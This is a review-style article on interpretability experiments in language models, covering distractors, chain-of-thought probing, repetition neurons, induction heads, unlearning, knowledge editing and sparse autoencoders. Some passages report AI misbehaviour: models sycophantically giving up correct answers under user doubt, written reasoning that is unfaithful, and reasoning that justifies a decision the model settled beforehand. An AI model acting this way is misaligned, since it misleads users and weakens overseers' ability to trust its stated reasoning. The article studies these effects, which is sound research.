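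Peggy has 5 apples. Walter has 2 more apples than Peggy. Judy's mother has 3 fewer apples than Peggy. Judy has 2 more apples than Walter. How many apples does Judy have?

The shortest solution has three steps: Peggy has 5, Walter has 7 and Judy has 9. The sentence about Judy's mother is a distractor. It doesn't help solve the problem, but a model that relies on word overlap may choose it because it shares a name with the question.

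The researchers first added one distractor to each problem and counted how often the models used it. They used 76 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and artificial ones. The table compares, in percentages, the results for a distractor about an unrelated person and one that shares a name with the question.

| Model | GSM8K, unrelated | GSM8K, shared name | Artificial, unrelated | Artificial, shared name |
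|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 18.4 | 57.9 | 10.3 | 42.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.2 | 69.7 | 32.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 67.1 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | 21.1 | 35.5 | 0.0 | near 0 |

The shared name misled all four models on GSM8K but only two on the artificial problems. On those, GPT-3.5 was more sensitive to position, and used a distractor near the start of the text in 49 percent of problems. The GSM8K figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted a distractor as used whenever its numbers appeared in the solution, which can happen by coincidence.

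The main experiment tested at which steps such cues mislead the models. Each artificial problem needed five steps, and at each step the model chose between the right sentence and a matching distractor. Aoki and colleagues supplied the correct earlier steps so that mistakes didn't carry over. They left out the first and last steps, partly because shared words alone can identify the right last step.

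The models chose distractors more often when more steps remained, typically more than half of the time. This rate fell most clearly for PaLM 2 and GPT-4 as they neared the goal. Aoki and colleagues concluded that a model can plan only a few steps ahead and uses shallow cues when the goal is further away. This is plausible, but every problem had five steps, so the steps furthest from the goal were also the earliest. The models may do worse at the start of a solution because there is little text to build on. Comparing problems of different lengths would distinguish the two explanations.

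Aoki and Sakaguchi have since worked on bottlenecks in the abstract reasoning of language models. The Tohoku NLP Group announced a poster on this subject for a Japanese AI conference in June 2026.

### Why search needs more than one pass

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue from theory that models need intermediate steps. Inui is one of the five authors. They define reasoning as a search that moves through a series of states:

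$$s_1 = f_1(x), \qquad s_t = f_t(s_{t-1}), \qquad k = \min\{t : H(x, s_t) = 1\}$$

Here $x$ is the problem and $s_t$ is the state, meaning what the system has worked out after $t$ steps. The state determines the next operation $f_t$, and the search stops at the first step $k$ where the state passes the goal test $H$. The number of steps depends on the problem, so it can't be fixed in advance.

A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one forward pass (one run through all its layers) it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, with limited numerical precision, a single pass can compute only functions in the class TC⁰, which are those that fixed-depth circuits can compute for inputs of any length. Most theorists believe that general search is outside this class, though nobody has proved it. Writing out steps removes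 the limit because each step becomes input for the next pass. In an idealized setting, a Transformer that writes $t$ tokens can simulate $t$ steps of any computer program.

Nwadike and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge reasoning by its intermediate steps and not only by the final answer. A correct answer can come from memory or from a simple association. In one benchmark question, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the link between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to answer where he might go. Even a problem that requires search can lose its value as a test if the model has trained on thousands of similar ones.

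Two standards have been proposed for written reasoning steps. Steps are faithful if the model relied on them, and researchers can test this by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Steps are valid if each one is correct and consistent with the others.

The theory is sound, but it explains less about the arithmetic experiments than it seems to, because it concerns problems of unlimited length. Kudo and colleagues' problems need at most three additions, which should fit easily into the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B. The model could in principle have found the answer while reading the problem, so its training, rather than the theorem, explains why it didn't.

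The theory also doesn't require the steps to be readable. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) studies models that take extra steps in their hidden states without writing anything down. It compares these states with a search through a graph, in which each step moves from all the points reached so far to their neighbors, and concludes that the models learn such a search and can use it at greater depths. Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning can be internal, but reply that designs which train efficiently have to cap the number of internal steps, and that outsiders usually can't inspect the hidden states of leading commercial models. The second objection is practical and doesn't apply to open models like those in the probing study.

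### Where the theory and the experiments disagree

The patching results support the view that written steps can be part of the computation. But Nwadike and colleagues say that studying chains of thought with a fixed number of steps is a common mistake, and they name two of Kudo's papers, both with Inui as a co-author, as examples. A fixed number of steps can't support search, because harder problems need more steps.

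The criticism is fair for the main experiments, where the examples in the prompt show the exact number of steps. But in one control, Kudo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 50 randomly generated examples instead, and the values became readable at the same points. The model can therefore choose a suitable procedure, at least for short problems.

Neither of the proposed standards would catch the mistakes that Aoki and colleagues found. The statement "Judy's mother has 2 apples" is correct and consistent with the rest of the solution, but it doesn't bring the model closer to the answer. Judging reasoning as search would also require measuring whether each step makes progress toward the answer, which is easy in an artificial problem with one shortest solution but hard in most real problems.

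There is also direct evidence that written steps often aren't faithful. Tamera Lanham and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model's answer can stay the same after someone shortens its reasoning or inserts errors into it. Nwadike and colleagues treat this as a problem to solve rather than a reason to give up on written steps. That goal is reasonable, but until a model passes tests like Lanham's, its steps are weak evidence of how it reached an answer.

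### Reasoning models

Developers train current reasoning models to write long chains of thought before they answer. None of the nine models in the probing study was a reasoning model, and evidence from reasoning models gives less support to the idea that models decide while writing. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines how models decide whether to call an external tool, such as a search engine. A linear probe could predict the decision with high confidence before the model began its answer, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

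These results are consistent with the arithmetic ones. A model can often decide whether to use a tool from the question alone, whereas the value of A depends on the value of B. Kudo and colleagues point to the same difference in work by Kyle Cox, who could predict a model's yes-or-no answer from the end of the prompt when factual knowledge was enough, but had trouble doing so in a multi-step logic task. The most likely explanation is that a model settles early whatever it can determine without intermediate steps. Most real requests contain both kinds of decision, so a model might choose its conclusion in advance and still compute the numbers in its argument as it goes.

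According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), probes on the first few tokens of reasoning can predict whether the final answer will be correct, even after controlling for difficulty. That doesn't mean the model already has the answer, just as a student may know they can solve an exam question before they have solved it.

How much long reasoning helps also depends on the task. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), small models learned a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Writing out failed attempts and backtracking became a better use of computation as the search grew deeper, as the theory would suggest. But *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models do as well or better when they write a solution without the long thinking first, if they get enough attempts and one correct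 solution counts as success. On some problems, several short attempts can therefore replace one long search, and a long chain of thought on those problems doesn't show that the model needed it.

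## Switching off and steering neurons and attention heads

In the arithmetic experiments, each patch replaced the hidden states of an entire equation in four layers. The results show which part of the text an answer depends on, but not which neurons or heads it depends on. Members of the same groups have also intervened on individual components or small sets of them. They usually rank the components by some measurement, change the top ones during a run, and compare the effect with changing randomly chosen ones.

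### Neurons that make a model repeat itself

Language models sometimes write the same phrase over and over, especially when they always pick the most probable next token. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for feed-forward neurons responsible for this in three English models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and one smaller Japanese model.

They collected 1,000 texts from each model in which the same ten tokens occurred three times at equal intervals. For every neuron $n$, they then compared the average activation in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with the average in the 30 tokens after:

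$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n^{\,\mathrm{after}} - \bar{a}_n^{\,\mathrm{before}}$$

A neuron that averages 0.2 before and 1.5 after gets a score of 1.3. The neurons with the highest scores are the repetition neurons. The last layer has the most of them, and the middle layers have a smaller cluster.

Hiraoka and Inui tested these neurons on 100 new repetitive texts per model by setting their activations to zero from the point where the repetition began. The number of texts with repetition fell by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent with the best settings, more than with randomly chosen neurons. In one text, Gemma-2B was listing the features of a home and kept repeating "The driveway?". With 600 repetition neurons switched off, it continued with an ordinary sentence. The English models became only moderately worse at predicting normal text.

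They also did the opposite, adding 1 to the repetition neurons' activations in texts without repetition. This caused more repetition than adding 1 to random neurons, though that also caused a lot. In a typical case, the model finished its sentence and then started copying text from before the intervention. Activating several hundred repetition neurons also raised the perplexity of two models above 100. A model apparently tends to repeat itself however it is damaged, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the first.

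The first experiment also has a weak control. Only a few neurons are strongly active at any moment, so setting a random neuron to zero usually changes very little. Hiraoka and Inui selected the repetition neurons for high activation in these passages, so switching them off removes much more from the hidden state. A fairer control would be equally active neurons whose activation was just as high before the repetition began.

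The researchers estimated that these neurons account for roughly 30 percent of the repetition problem and left the other 70 percent open.

### Induction heads and late neurons

Models also need to copy. During in-context learning, a model works out a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, without changing its parameters. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, argues that induction heads play a major role in this. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) therefore asks whether one can reduce repetition without harming in-context learning.

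They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons and 1,024 heads. After seeing ten labeled examples, the model had to label short sequences "Foo" if they followed a pattern and "Bar" if they didn't. The pattern was a repetition such as XHXH, a recursion such as VDDD, or a center-embedding such as XBVBX. In two other tasks, the pattern was a pair of categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal.

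The researchers found repetition neurons by the same method as before. To find induction heads, they repeated random sequences of 50 tokens and ranked the heads by how much attention weight each gave to the token that should come next. They then set the neurons' activations or the heads' attention weights to zero.

The table shows the change in recall in percentage points. Recall is the share of sequences that the model labels correctly. The first three columns of numbers are for sequences with a pattern.

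| Task | 250 middle-layer neurons off | 250 late-layer neurons off | Top 3% of induction heads off | Same heads off, sequences without a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 | +14.5 |
| Recursion | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 | +18.7 |
| Center-embedding | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 | +37.9 |
| Word pairs 1 | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 | +3.2 |
| Word pairs 2 | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 | +18.3 |

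Three percent of the heads is 31 heads. One passage in the paper attributes nearly the same losses to just three heads, which is probably a mistake for 3 percent.

The last column suggests that pattern recognition broke down less completely than Doan and colleagues concluded. When recall falls for "Foo" sequences and rises for "Bar" sequences, the model has partly just shifted toward answering "Bar". Half of the sequences have a pattern and half don't, so accuracy over all sequences fell by 19 to 31 points, which is serious but far less than the 53 to 77 point drop in recall for "Foo" sequences. The researchers noticed the shift toward "Bar" and described the model as less biased toward detecting repetition. Swapping the two labels would show whether some of these components favor the word "Foo" rather than the pattern.

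### Whether the heads activate the neurons

When Doan and colleagues removed the heads and the late-layer neurons together, recall for sequences with a pattern fell by more than 90 percent in three of the five tasks. Removing random heads and neurons had almost no effect. The researchers concluded that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate late-layer neurons that carry out the repetition.

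The joint experiment doesn't establish this order. If the heads influenced the answer only by activating these neurons, removing the neurons after removing all the heads would do no further damage. The larger joint effect could mean that the heads and neurons contribute separately, or that some induction heads outside the top 3 percent were still activating the neurons. Removing the heads and recording whether the neurons' activations fall would test the order directly. Doan and colleagues acknowledged that they assigned these roles purely from the effects of ablation, and that tracing activations would be a useful check.

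They suggest switching off only the middle-layer repetition neurons, which reduced repetition and hardly affected the pattern tasks. Translation quality changed by only −0.8 to +0.2 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. Switching off the late-layer repetition neurons lowered BLEU by 3.6 to 12.0 points. Translating a sentence doesn't require repeating a phrase, so these neurons probably do more than produce repetition.

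Repetition in generated text is also hard to attribute to particular heads. Removing the top 3 percent of induction heads sharply reduced repetition, but removing random heads also reduced it somewhat, and removing more induction heads brought it back.

### Cutting the path from examples to answer

The pattern tasks are artificial, and it isn't obvious how an induction head would help with a real one. If a prompt contains labeled film reviews followed by an unlabeled one, the new review won't repeat any of the earlier ones word for word. Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, proposed that the model matches meanings instead of words, in three steps:

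1. The model collects the meaning of each review at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:".
2. Attention heads copy this information from the colon to the label, so that the hidden state of "negative" also describes the review it belongs to.
3. At the colon after the new review, induction heads look for labels whose reviews are similar and copy information from them.

Cho did nearly all the work at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and RIKEN. In the main test, the researchers cut the attention links that each step needs in Llama 3 8B. They used six sentence classification datasets and put four examples in each prompt. As a control, they cut an equal number of other links, chosen at random. Accuracy was 68.6 percent with all links in place. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when they cut the links in all layers.

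| Links cut | Loss | Loss with random links |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: from each example's text to its colon | 30.6 | 1.6 |
| Step 1: from the new text to its colon | 28.4 | 0.6 |
| Step 2: from each example's colon to its label | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Step 3: from the examples' labels to the new text's colon | 10.2 | 0.1 |

All four losses are clearly larger than in the control, so the model uses these links. The loss in the second row is unsurprising, because the model gives its answer at that colon and has lost most of its access to the text it should classify.

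The results for steps 2 and 3 count against the idea of a single chain. The examples raised accuracy by 17.9 points. Cutting the links in step 3 should have removed about all of that gain, since the final colon could no longer draw on the examples' labels, but it lowered accuracy by only 10.2 points. More than 40 percent of the examples' benefit reached the answer some other way. Step 2 matters even less, although step 3 is supposed to depend on it. Perhaps a positive review resembles the word "positive" closely enough that the model can match them without knowing which review the label came from.

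Cho and colleagues called these other routes "bypass mechanisms". They had found that examples help the model encode the new text better, which could explain some of the remaining benefit. Another route runs directly from one colon to the next, because the model has already computed an answer at each earlier colon. Cutting these links lowered the score by up to 1.6 points. They still concluded that their three steps dominate, which is reasonable for step 1 but less so for step 2.

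They also found that more than half of the induction heads in Llama 3 70B, which are identified by where they attend, don't favor the correct labels. Many of these heads copy label information almost at random, which may explain why models tend to prefer the most common label in the examples.

### Heads that connect "who" with its verb

A model may also reuse the same heads for different sentence structures. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested this with patching. Compare these two beginnings:

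- The man knows who the teacher liked
- The man knows that the teacher liked

The first can end there because "who" is already the object of "liked", but the second needs an object, such as "her". Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after the verb a gap. The researchers tested seven constructions with this relationship, including direct questions and relative clauses. As a control, they used sentences about capital cities, in which the model has to connect two distant words through knowledge rather than grammar.

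They ran the first sentence but replaced the output of one component with its output for the second, and measured how much the odds of the two continuations changed. For sentences with gaps, the score is equivalent to

$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{"."})}{p(\text{"her"})} \cdot \frac{p^*(\text{"her"})}{p^*(\text{"."})}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability before the patch and $p^*$ the probability after it. If the model favors the period by 4 to 1 before the patch and "her" by 2 to 1 afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 8 and the score is 2.08.

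In Pythia 1B, the same three heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9 (counting from zero), stood out at the verb in all seven constructions. The sentences about capitals gave a different pattern. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a small set of shared heads. Kumon and Yanaka then looked at words like "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation or a question. They found no shared mechanism for these words, because the components involved varied between contexts.

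To test the three heads independently, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' output by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and ran BLiMP, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability. Amplifying the heads improved accuracy on most sentences with gaps, including types they hadn't used to find the heads. But it also improved accuracy on other kinds of grammar, such as subject-verb agreement across a relative clause or another phrase. They concluded that the heads might help with hierarchical sentence structure in general.

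Without the tests on other grammatical phenomena, Kumon and Yanaka's patching experiments would have suggested that the three heads specialize in fillers and gaps.

They also compared patching with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction for the intervention. The trained directions worked much less well on sentences with new vocabulary and a different template, while patching gave consistent results and requires no training. An intervention can therefore depend on its training data, as a probe can.

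### Steering a model to keep a correct answer

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, including Inui, used probes to choose where to intervene. They present the work as a way to make models more trustworthy. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. They studied cases where a model answers a question correctly, the user says something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer.

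The researchers used 817 questions about common misconceptions. When challenged, Gemma-3-4B changed 21 percent of its answers from right to wrong and 11 percent from wrong to right. They trained linear probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it didn't, then shifted the activations along the probes' directions, away from giving in. In the attention blocks, they steered only the heads with the most accurate probes. Most of these heads are in the middle layers.

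The table shows how often a correct first answer became wrong and how often the second answer was correct, in percent.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B, became wrong | Gemma-3-4B, second answer correct | Llama-3.2-3B, became wrong | Llama-3.2-3B, second answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 37.2 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 48.1 | 37.5 | 48.2 |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 39.0 |
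| Probe direction, heads | 34.4 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 49.3 |
| Probe direction, feed-forward network | 43.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 39.8 |
| Probe direction, hidden state | 41.2 | 46.9 | 44.2 | 39.0 |

Steering the heads worked best on this dataset and barely changed the accuracy of first answers. But in Llama-3.2-3B, steering in a random direction also lowered the rate by 9 points, a third of the total improvement, so part of the effect doesn't depend on the chosen direction. On two other sets of questions, steering reduced the rate by between 0.9 and 7.6 points. On one of them, instructing Llama-3.2-3B to stay truthful worked slightly better than steering.

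The two measures together also show that steering affects the two models differently. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gain in second-answer accuracy comes entirely from keeping first answers that were right. In Gemma-3-4B, more than half of the gain comes from correcting first answers that were wrong, which could not happen if steering only made the model less likely to change its answers.

The probes' accuracy was a poor guide to where steering would work. Probes on Gemma's hidden state reached 99.6 percent accuracy, yet steering the hidden state didn't reduce sycophancy in that model. One reason may be that the probes detect superficial wording. In the paper's example, the two dialogues are identical until the model's second answer, so a probe can tell them apart only by something in that answer, perhaps just a phrase like "My apologies". The steering must affect more than such phrases, because in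 several examples the steered model still apologized but then gave the right facts.

Genadi and colleagues also found that the 32 heads with the most accurate probes gave more attention weight to the user's doubt and the model's apology than the 32 with the least accurate probes. They used weights without vector lengths, and they cited the 2019 dispute as a reason to treat this finding only as a correlation. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) had described a similar attention pattern in 64 heads, which it chose by their effect on the output rather than by probe accuracy. It then tested those heads by ablation, replacing their outputs with averages. The two studies chose heads in very different ways and found a similar pattern, which is better evidence than the attention weights in either study alone.

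Stronger steering also moved the model's output further from its original distribution. The researchers didn't measure how this affected the model's style or its behavior on tasks other than answering questions.

### Unlearning false beliefs

All these interventions last only while the program applies them. Unlearning instead changes the model's parameters, by training it to make certain text less probable. In *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025) used unlearning on "spurious beliefs", false statements that a model treats as true. The method doesn't identify particular neurons or heads.

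To find a belief, they gave the model a question and its wrong answer and had it fill in a statement between them. The search favored statements that were plausible after the question and made the wrong answer likely. Asked which animal has the best camouflage in the Sahara, OLMo 7B had chosen the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird. The search produced the statement that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend into the Sahara's sand.

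They repeated this with the correct answer to get a true belief and then trained the model on both:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \left[\,L(\text{wrong answer, false belief}) - \lambda\, L(\text{right answer, true belief})\,\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $L$ for the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. Training makes the first text less probable and the second more probable, and $\lambda = 0.5$ sets the balance between these two effects.

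The training raised accuracy on new questions by 2.0 to 4.2 points across three models and three datasets. A version that used only the answers lowered it every time, and one that used statements from the training data instead of generated beliefs mostly left it unchanged or lowered it.

With the method, OLMo corrected 86.6 percent of its earlier mistakes on the training set of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, but got 3.9 percent of its previously correct answers wrong. Most answers had been correct, so these percentages amount to about 4,200 answers corrected and 2,500 lost. In other combinations of model and dataset, up to 10.6 percent of the correct answers became wrong. Niwa and colleagues described the method as improving answers without harming overall performance, which is true only of the total number of correct answers.

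The results show that the generated statements are useful for training, but not that the model had relied on them. The search looks for a statement that would justify the wrong answer, and it would find one even if the model had guessed. The researchers noted that training on explanations can also help for more general reasons. They had not yet asked people to judge whether the statements were plausible.

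Unlearning one statement can also leave similar statements intact. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making one continuation less likely makes others more likely. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that the probability tends to move to similar continuations, and proposes including the model's own confident predictions among the unlearning targets. Niwa and colleagues targeted only one false belief per question, but they also trained on the true belief at the same time, which may have reduced the problem.

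### Deleting facts about popular entities

*The Curse of Popularity* (Takahashi et al., 2024) measured how deleting a single fact from a language model affects its other knowledge. Nobody has a complete list of the facts stored in a real model, so the researchers trained one on an artificial network of entities and relations. They then deleted one fact at a time and compared the model's accuracy on the trained facts before and after. Deleting facts about popular entities, which have many connections to others, had catastrophic side effects.

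They used ROME, an editing method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It changes one matrix in one feed-forward network by adding the product of two vectors:

$$\boldsymbol{x}\left(\boldsymbol{W} + \boldsymbol{u}^\top\boldsymbol{v}\right) = \boldsymbol{x}\boldsymbol{W} + \left(\boldsymbol{x}\boldsymbol{u}^\top\right)\boldsymbol{v}$$

The edit leaves an input $\boldsymbol{x}$ unaffected only if $\boldsymbol{x}$ is perpendicular to $\boldsymbol{u}$. ROME chooses $\boldsymbol{u}$ for the last token of the entity's name, and the model's input at that token is likely to be similar whichever fact someone asks for. This may be why editing popular entities is a problem, since an edit to an entity with 200 known facts endangers 199 others, compared with just one for an entity with two. If so, the damage is as much evidence about ROME as about how models store knowledge. A method that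 acts on the relation as well as the entity might do less harm.

Tests with other methods suggest that side effects are common but vary in size:

- *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) reports that deleting concepts at the top of a hierarchy has stronger effects on those below than the reverse. In some of its biology tests, however, the figures for the top, middle and bottom levels are identical.
- *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined a model that had unlearned Harry Potter. It completed sentences about unrelated people and things less accurately and more vaguely, but the difference was mild.
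- *Confess What You Know* (2026) found that trying to delete things a model hardly knows can damage what it should keep.

The last finding follows partly from the softmax function. When training lowers a token's probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's score has size $1 - p$. This is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01, so basic unlearning makes its largest changes for tokens the model was already unlikely to produce.

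### Why an effect does not reveal a function

An ablation may have no effect because another component compensates for the missing one. Suppose a model gives the right answer if that answer's score leads by at least 2 points, and two heads each add 3 points to the lead. Removing either head leaves a lead of 3, so only removing both changes the answer. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described heads in GPT-2 that take over when other heads with the same function are missing.

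Doan and colleagues similarly suggested that later layers compensate, because switching off the middle-layer neurons hardly affected the pattern tasks. But they didn't check whether the later layers behave differently after the ablation, and the neurons may simply be unimportant for these tasks. Cho and colleagues have the best evidence of alternative routes, because they knew how accurate the model should have been if the link they cut had been the only route.

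A large effect is also ambiguous, because removing a component that many tasks depend on will damage whichever task the researcher tests. Researchers can detect this only by measuring other tasks too, and the studies differ a lot in how thoroughly they did so.

| Study | Control condition | Test for other routes | Effects measured elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiraoka and Inui | Random neurons | None | Prediction of ordinary text |
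| Doan and colleagues | Random neurons and heads | Removed heads and neurons together | Sentiment and translation |
| Cho and colleagues | Random links | Compared the loss with having no examples; cut one shortcut | None in the main test |
| Kumon and Yanaka | Sentences about capitals | None | Other kinds of grammar |
| Genadi and colleagues | Random directions; an instruction | None | First answers; shift in output probabilities |
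| Niwa and colleagues | Other training targets | None | Formerly correct answers |
| Takahashi and colleagues | Entities of different popularity | None | The other trained facts |

Doan and colleagues saw broken outputs after removing induction heads, which suggests that the ablation put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary text. Kumon and Yanaka's patches are less likely to do this because each replacement value came from a normal sentence that differed from the original in only one place. A change in the output is therefore more likely to reflect the difference between "who" and "that" than general damage to the model.

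## Sparse features and changes during training

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the effects of switching them off hard to interpret. If a neuron responds to both DNA sequences and legal terms, you can't tell from its activation alone which of the two a text is about.

A common explanation is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. A model needs to represent more concepts than its hidden state has entries, so it gives each concept a direction instead of an entry of its own. The hidden state is then a sum

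$$\boldsymbol{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\boldsymbol{f}_j$$

where $\boldsymbol{f}_j$ is the direction of concept $j$, $a_j$ is its strength, and $m$ is much larger than the number of entries. For example, a hidden state with two entries can represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each of the three changes the first entry, so that entry has no single meaning. If all three are equally strong, they cancel out and the hidden state is zero. The arrangement therefore works only if the strengths are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero at any moment.

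### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions without labels. Researchers train it on hidden states they have saved from a language model. In the version that the Tohoku and RIKEN researchers use, the encoder computes a score for each of $n$ features, and the TopK rule keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

$$\boldsymbol{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\left((\boldsymbol{x} - \boldsymbol{b})\,\boldsymbol{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

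The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from the features that remain, and training reduces the squared error:

$$\hat{\boldsymbol{x}} = \boldsymbol{z}\,\boldsymbol{W}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \boldsymbol{b}, \qquad L = \|\boldsymbol{x} - \hat{\boldsymbol{x}}\|^2$$

Each row of $\boldsymbol{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. With the three directions above as features, $\boldsymbol{b} = 0$ and $K = 1$, the hidden state (2, 0) gets the scores 2, −1 and −1. The encoder keeps only the 2, and the decoder returns 2 · (1, 0) = (2, 0), the original hidden state.

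Older autoencoders set negative scores to zero and add a penalty $\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$ to the loss, so that training favors few and small activations. They have no fixed limit on the number of active features.

The loss doesn't measure whether features are meaningful. Researchers hope that the easiest way to rebuild hidden states from a few features is to use the model's own concepts, but they have to check this afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each feature.

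### When English and Japanese features appear

Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, used autoencoders to study how a model comes to connect two languages. They chose the LLM-jp models, which a Japanese project trained mainly on English and Japanese text, partly because checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training) are available. Researchers need checkpoints to tell whether a feature that responds to both languages in the finished model did so from the start or began as an English feature.

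Inaba and colleagues examined all layers of five models, from 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters, at up to 16 checkpoints. According to their slides, this made 1,572 combinations of model, layer and checkpoint. They trained a separate autoencoder for each combination on equal amounts of English and Japanese Wikipedia text. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time.

They called a feature English or Japanese if more than 90 percent of its strong activations were in that language, and mixed otherwise. A mixed feature may respond to a shared meaning or to random tokens, so they also measured its "monosemanticity":

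$$R = 1 - \frac{H_{\mathrm{semantic}}}{H_{\mathrm{token}}}$$

$H_{\mathrm{token}}$ is the entropy of the tokens that activate the feature, and is higher when those tokens are more varied. $H_{\mathrm{semantic}}$ is the entropy after grouping tokens with similar vectors. If "dog" accounts for 50 percent of a feature's activations, "cat" for 40 percent and "hat" for 10 percent, grouping the two animals gives a score of 0.66.

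In layer 14 of the largest model, the features changed as follows:

| Training tokens so far | Typical features | Examples of what activates one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 billion | Mixed, low monosemanticity | Unrelated fragments in both languages |
| 0.4 to 4 billion | More English and Japanese ones, rising monosemanticity | "give", "gave" and "given"; Japanese names of countries |
| Over 4 billion | More mixed ones again, monosemanticity still high | "assign" and its Japanese translation |

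Inaba and colleagues concluded that the models first learn the languages separately and then align them. The separate phase takes up only 4 billion of the roughly 2 trillion training tokens, or 0.2 percent.

The finding that the model learns its languages separately may also have a simpler explanation. The first version of the study, *How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025), covered one model at six checkpoints, and the researchers sorted 100 features per checkpoint by hand. Features for single tokens, such as " known", became more common up to the middle of training, and features for broader concepts increased later. A feature for " known" is almost certainly specific to English, because Japanese text rarely contains that token. A model that learns words before concepts will therefore seem to learn its languages separately, so the two findings may describe the same change.

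The monosemanticity score has a related weakness. A feature that responds only to " known" scores 1 by definition. If one in a hundred of its activations comes from an unrelated token, grouping does not change the entropy, so the score falls to 0.

### Where the languages align

The alignment is strongest in the middle layers and in larger models. Late in training, the share of mixed features rose less in the middle layers of the 150-million-parameter model, and the mixed features there were less likely to have a consistent meaning.

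In the upper layers, features tend to respond to phrases of several tokens, such as "brick and sandstone" or parts of a Japanese address. A score based on single tokens can't capture the meaning of a phrase, which may explain why monosemanticity is lower there.

Features in the lower layers often respond to unrelated tokens; for example, one responds to both "on" and the Japanese word for Antarctica. Inaba and colleagues pointed out that the vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, three times the number of features in the autoencoder. The low scores may therefore be due as much to the autoencoder's size as to the model.

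### Adding bilingual features to an earlier checkpoint

Checkpoints also make an unusual intervention possible. Inaba and colleagues ran the same text through the finished 3.7-billion-parameter model and an earlier checkpoint of it. They encoded the finished model's hidden state in layer 14, kept only the chosen features, and added a tenth of the decoded result to the earlier model's hidden state:

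$$\boldsymbol{x}_{\mathrm{mid}} \leftarrow \boldsymbol{x}_{\mathrm{mid}} + 0.1 \cdot D\left(\mathrm{mask} \odot E(\boldsymbol{x}_{\mathrm{full}})\right)$$

$E$ and $D$ are the encoder and decoder, and the mask selects 5,000 English, Japanese or mixed features. The paper calls the earlier checkpoint "mid-training", but that checkpoint had been trained on only about 40 billion tokens, or 2 percent of the total. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality, and higher scores are better.

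| Features added | Perplexity, English | Perplexity, Japanese | COMET, into Japanese | COMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 25.78 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| English | 18.53 | 25.64 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| Japanese | 18.65 | 25.33 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Mixed | 18.36 | 25.20 | 62.5 | 57.2 |

Mixed features improved text prediction the most, even in English alone, though they lowered perplexity by only about 2 percent. They also did best for both languages in all nine combinations of strength and number of features the researchers tried.

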